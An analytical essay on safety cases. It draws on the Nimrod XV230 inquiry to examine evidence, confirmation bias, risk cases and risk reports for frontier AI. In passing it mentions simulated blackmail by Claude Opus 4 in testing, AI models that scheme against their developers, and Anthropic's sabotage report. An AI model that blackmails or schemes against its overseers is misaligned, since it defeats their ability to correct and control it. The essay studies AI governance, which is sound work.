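Good evidence about a danger can fail to reach the safety case. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident.

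That conclusion was reached with hindsight, but it supports both a critical and a favourable view of safety cases. A bad safety case helped to hide a fatal risk, and Haddon-Cave believed that a good one would have exposed it.

### The Nimrod safety case

A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried very hot air through a compartment low in the fuselage. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in near the duct. If he was right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, so a search for parts that might break could easily have missed the danger. The danger had built up as the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a further hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

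The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several statements in the finished work that did not match the aircraft:

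| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
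| A fuel coupling will leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

If the figure in the last row was for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce a leak every fortnight.

Accounts differ on the first row. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system. The manual's version is worse, because a reader who believes a system will put out a fire has less reason to ask how a fire might start.

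BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. According to the review, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and failed to read the company's reports carefully. It later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting, then approved the work without reading any of the reports.

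### Faults of evidence, argument and process

Several factual statements in the Nimrod safety case were false, which fits the forum commenter's view that a safety case depends on its evidence. But people at the ministry already had better evidence. Crews knew when the duct was in use, and maintenance staff knew how often couplings leaked. Nobody from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. People could get full access to it only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

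The argument would have been faulty even if its facts had been accurate. Perfect insulation would have made the duct's surface cooler than the air inside, which was at about 400 degrees, but a surface somewhat cooler than that may still be hot enough to ignite fuel. The hazard analysis also missed that the overflow valve was just ahead of the compartment, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there and get back into the fuselage. Finally, the conclusion that the aircraft was safe could not follow from a list with 40% of its hazards still open.

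Everyone involved seems to have filled that gap with the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of that time and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. The fleet had also lost at least three aircraft to other causes, one of them after a fire that the crew could not put out. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

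The faults of process allowed the other faults to go unnoticed. A reviewer who had looked for the evidence behind the claim about fire suppression would have found none, because the system did not exist. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation might have made the missing evidence more obvious, but only to someone who read it. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's long reorganisation, and its target of cutting the logistics branch's costs by 20% in five years, for drawing attention away from safety.

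### The proposal for risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in his speech, but he said that in the armed forces they had become long documents written by consultants, which lulled people into a false sense of security. Lord Cullen, whose inquiry into Piper Alpha had brought safety cases to the offshore industry, had heard similar complaints at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses described safety cases that outside consultants wrote to satisfy the regulations, and audits that checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice. A former railway inspector testified that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The same faults appeared in at least two industries, but inquiries mostly examine failures, so they can't show how common such faults are in safety cases that no accident has exposed.

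*The Nimrod Review* recommended that the ministry take the work back from industry and give maintenance crews and operators a major part in it. Each type of aircraft would have one short document for its whole life, backed by one risk register. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", to shift attention from assuming safety to managing risk, and to define it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had similar concerns, and thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where more work is necessary, since no system is absolutely safe.

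The government accepted much of the wider criticism. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told MPs about a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry manages airworthiness, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). But the authority's manual still uses the term "safety case", with a definition almost identical to the one Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. Feakins and colleagues, the York critics, write that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, but do not say why.

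One plausible reason is the wording of the proposed definition. The word "confirmation" invites a favourable answer as much as "safe" does, and the definition no longer mentions an argument or evidence. A team convinced that the Nimrod was safe anyway could have confirmed just as readily that its risks were under control.

Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers of an AI safety case also review a risk case, which argues that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Clymer and colleagues give little detail. The first objection is mainly about history. If people outside the developer wrote the risk case, reviewers could compare it with the safety case and might find hazards in one that are missing from the other.

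### Confirmation bias

The proposal for risk cases stems from a worry that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, made this objection in 2011. Buhl and colleagues list her among critics who think that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because it is very hard to write an adequate one or to review it effectively.

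The bias can do harm even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a system is dangerous and each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. A team that runs one test, chosen in advance, will get a false all-clear 10% of the time. A team that runs all five and builds its argument on any that come out well will have at least one false all-clear to cite 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Every result it cites will be genuine, so a reviewer could discover the problem only by learning about the other tests.

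Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised the same objection to safety cases for AI. He expects that writing one would harm researchers' thinking in practice, because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. Safety cases for AI may be especially prone to this problem, since many test results are open to interpretation. For example, Anthropic may have been right not to count simulated blackmail against its claim about Claude Opus 4's goals, but a team that wanted to reach that conclusion could easily have done so.

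Joshua Clymer had the opposite experience. Thinking about safety cases alerted him to the problem of rare faults and apparently made him more worried about AI. He expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. However, he was considering safety cases in general, and someone with a model to release next week might respond differently.

Another reply is to make searching for objections part of writing the safety case, as Assurance 2.0 does by recording them as "defeaters". The Nimrod's maintenance records would have supplied an obvious defeater. But the people who choose the defeaters may share the bias of those who write the argument, and they can record many weak objections while missing a strong one.

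Independent dissent is a better protection, although the Nimrod case shows that independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, yet it approved reports it had not read. OpenAI's new guidelines require a dissenting report, which is harder to write than an approval without reading the safety case. Reviewers also need to be good at criticising arguments. In a 2008 article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises, Kelly warned that organisations often recognise the skill of building a safety case but overlook the skill of criticising one. A capable reviewer can improve a report, as METR did when its questions about Anthropic's training led the company to correct its sabotage report.

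Feakins and colleagues instead argue that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the bureaucratic exercise that results when people do safety cases badly. He wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and they reply that developers who do a safety case properly will do this from the start of development.

Kelly gave a further reason to start early. He described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after finishing the design, when a bad finding would force an expensive change. They assemble whatever evidence they have and explain why each defect is acceptable. An AI developer that first looks for hazards in a finished model has the same incentive to justify defects rather than fix them. Starting earlier would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because the developer would still want to release the model.

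If every failure counts as a safety case done badly, no accident can be evidence against the method. Judging the method would then require knowing how often organisations do safety cases properly, and whether systems are safer when they do.

### How much researchers have measured

Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases for AI, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. They add that practitioners mostly consider it effective, citing a 2017 study by Rinehart and others, and that it is recognised best practice in the UK. Practitioners' opinions are some evidence, but people who have spent years writing safety cases rarely see what would have happened without them. Practitioners can also misjudge a safety case, since those who approved the Nimrod's presumably thought it was adequate.

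Wide use is also weak evidence that safety cases work. Clymer and colleagues introduced safety cases to AI partly by pointing out that six British industries used them, a count they took from a 2016 article by Sujan and others. That regulators have kept the method for decades makes it less likely to be useless, but they could also have kept it because it is familiar or because it makes clear who is responsible after an accident.

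British regulators have at least seen many real safety cases. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, has found poor ones that asserted claims instead of arguing for them, left assumptions unstated, or failed to identify or study major hazards. Others handled uncertain data badly or did not make clear who owned the document. The Military Aviation Authority reproduces HSE's list of these faults, without figures for how common each one is. The list shows that faults of argument and process also occur outside the armed forces, and that regulators sometimes catch them.

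Buhl and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to the nature of risk. A direct study would need a very large sample. Suppose 1% of systems without a safety case have a major accident within ten years, and a safety case halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No country has that many nuclear plants, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models. Regulators also tend to impose safety cases on a whole industry at once, often with other new rules, which leaves no comparison group.

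Testing the narrower question of whether a structured argument helps reviewers find mistakes would require far fewer participants. Researchers could plant a flaw in a set of documents and give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, but show only one group a diagram of the argument. If 40% of reviewers found the flaw without the diagram and 60% found it with one, about 97 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is not many more than took part in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

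Such an experiment might find that diagrams help reviewers or that they mislead them. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warns that complexity can give false comfort. Kelly, who helped to develop the notation, thinks that coloured and hyperlinked diagrams can make both authors and readers overconfident. He gives the example of a box containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a reference to the hazard log. These warnings come from experience and don't show how often a diagram misleads a careful reviewer. An experiment could also plant several kinds of flaw, such as a false fact, a missing hazard and a bad inference, all of which were present in the Nimrod safety case. A diagram might help reviewers find the bad inference but not the other two.

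### Risk reports instead of safety cases

For AI, the evidence is mainly a few opinions. For the forum post that drew the oil and gas commenter's question, the writer emailed researchers who work on AI safety cases and published answers from two, Clymer and an anonymous expert. The post's other views come from published work. The anonymous expert answered "Yes" when asked whether safety cases would have a strong positive influence on the safety of the most advanced AI, and thought they should probably be a large focus of AI governance. Clymer thought developers could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but did not expect them to be able to do so for extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years.

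Two people chosen because they work on safety cases can't represent the field, and if anything, they would probably favour the method. Yet Clymer, the first author of two of the main papers on AI safety cases, prefers risk reports in the near term. The post's author also came to doubt that the AI safety community should put more effort into safety cases at present.

Greenblatt prefers risk reports, such as Anthropic's on sabotage, as a transparency tool for three reasons. He doubts that companies can make strong safety cases, thinks a report avoids the pressure to argue for safety, and points out that people disagree so much about the risks that information is more useful to them than a verdict. He considers adequate protection especially unlikely if powerful AI arrives within about four years, because companies would need far better computer security and a way to deal with models that scheme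 against them. Clymer adds the practical reasons that safety cases take more work, create a stricter gate for AI development, and are associated in American politics with slow European regulation.

Greenblatt also worries about tests that could support a safety case if a model passed, but wouldn't change what anyone did if it failed. He thinks researchers who expect development to continue regardless would do better to produce evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

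The main argument against risk reports is that a developer can't fail one. A developer writing a safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, but a company can publish an honest risk report that describes a serious danger and still release the model the next day. Risk reports can suffer from confirmation bias too, because the company still chooses which tests to describe and how to rate the result, as Anthropic did with its ratings of "very low".

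Anthropic has since built its general policy on this format. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, relies on risk reports and published plans for improving safety. According to Semafor, the new version also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Using risk reports did not require dropping the pledge, but critics of risk reports would fear the two changes together, because the public learns more about the danger while the company gives up a commitment to act on it.

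The two sides disagree more about who can stop a release than about the documents. Greenblatt prefers risk analysis only when development would probably continue even if nobody could make a safety case. A regulator that can refuse permission, as in the British offshore industry, needs an argument it can reject. Without such a regulator, an unconvincing safety case may only make the developer's decision look better, and a frank list of dangers is probably more useful. For the Nimrod, a short report that 40% of the hazards were still open might have done more good than four years of work on a safety case. But according to the review, BAE Systems deliberately withheld that figure, and a different format would not have forced the company to disclose it.
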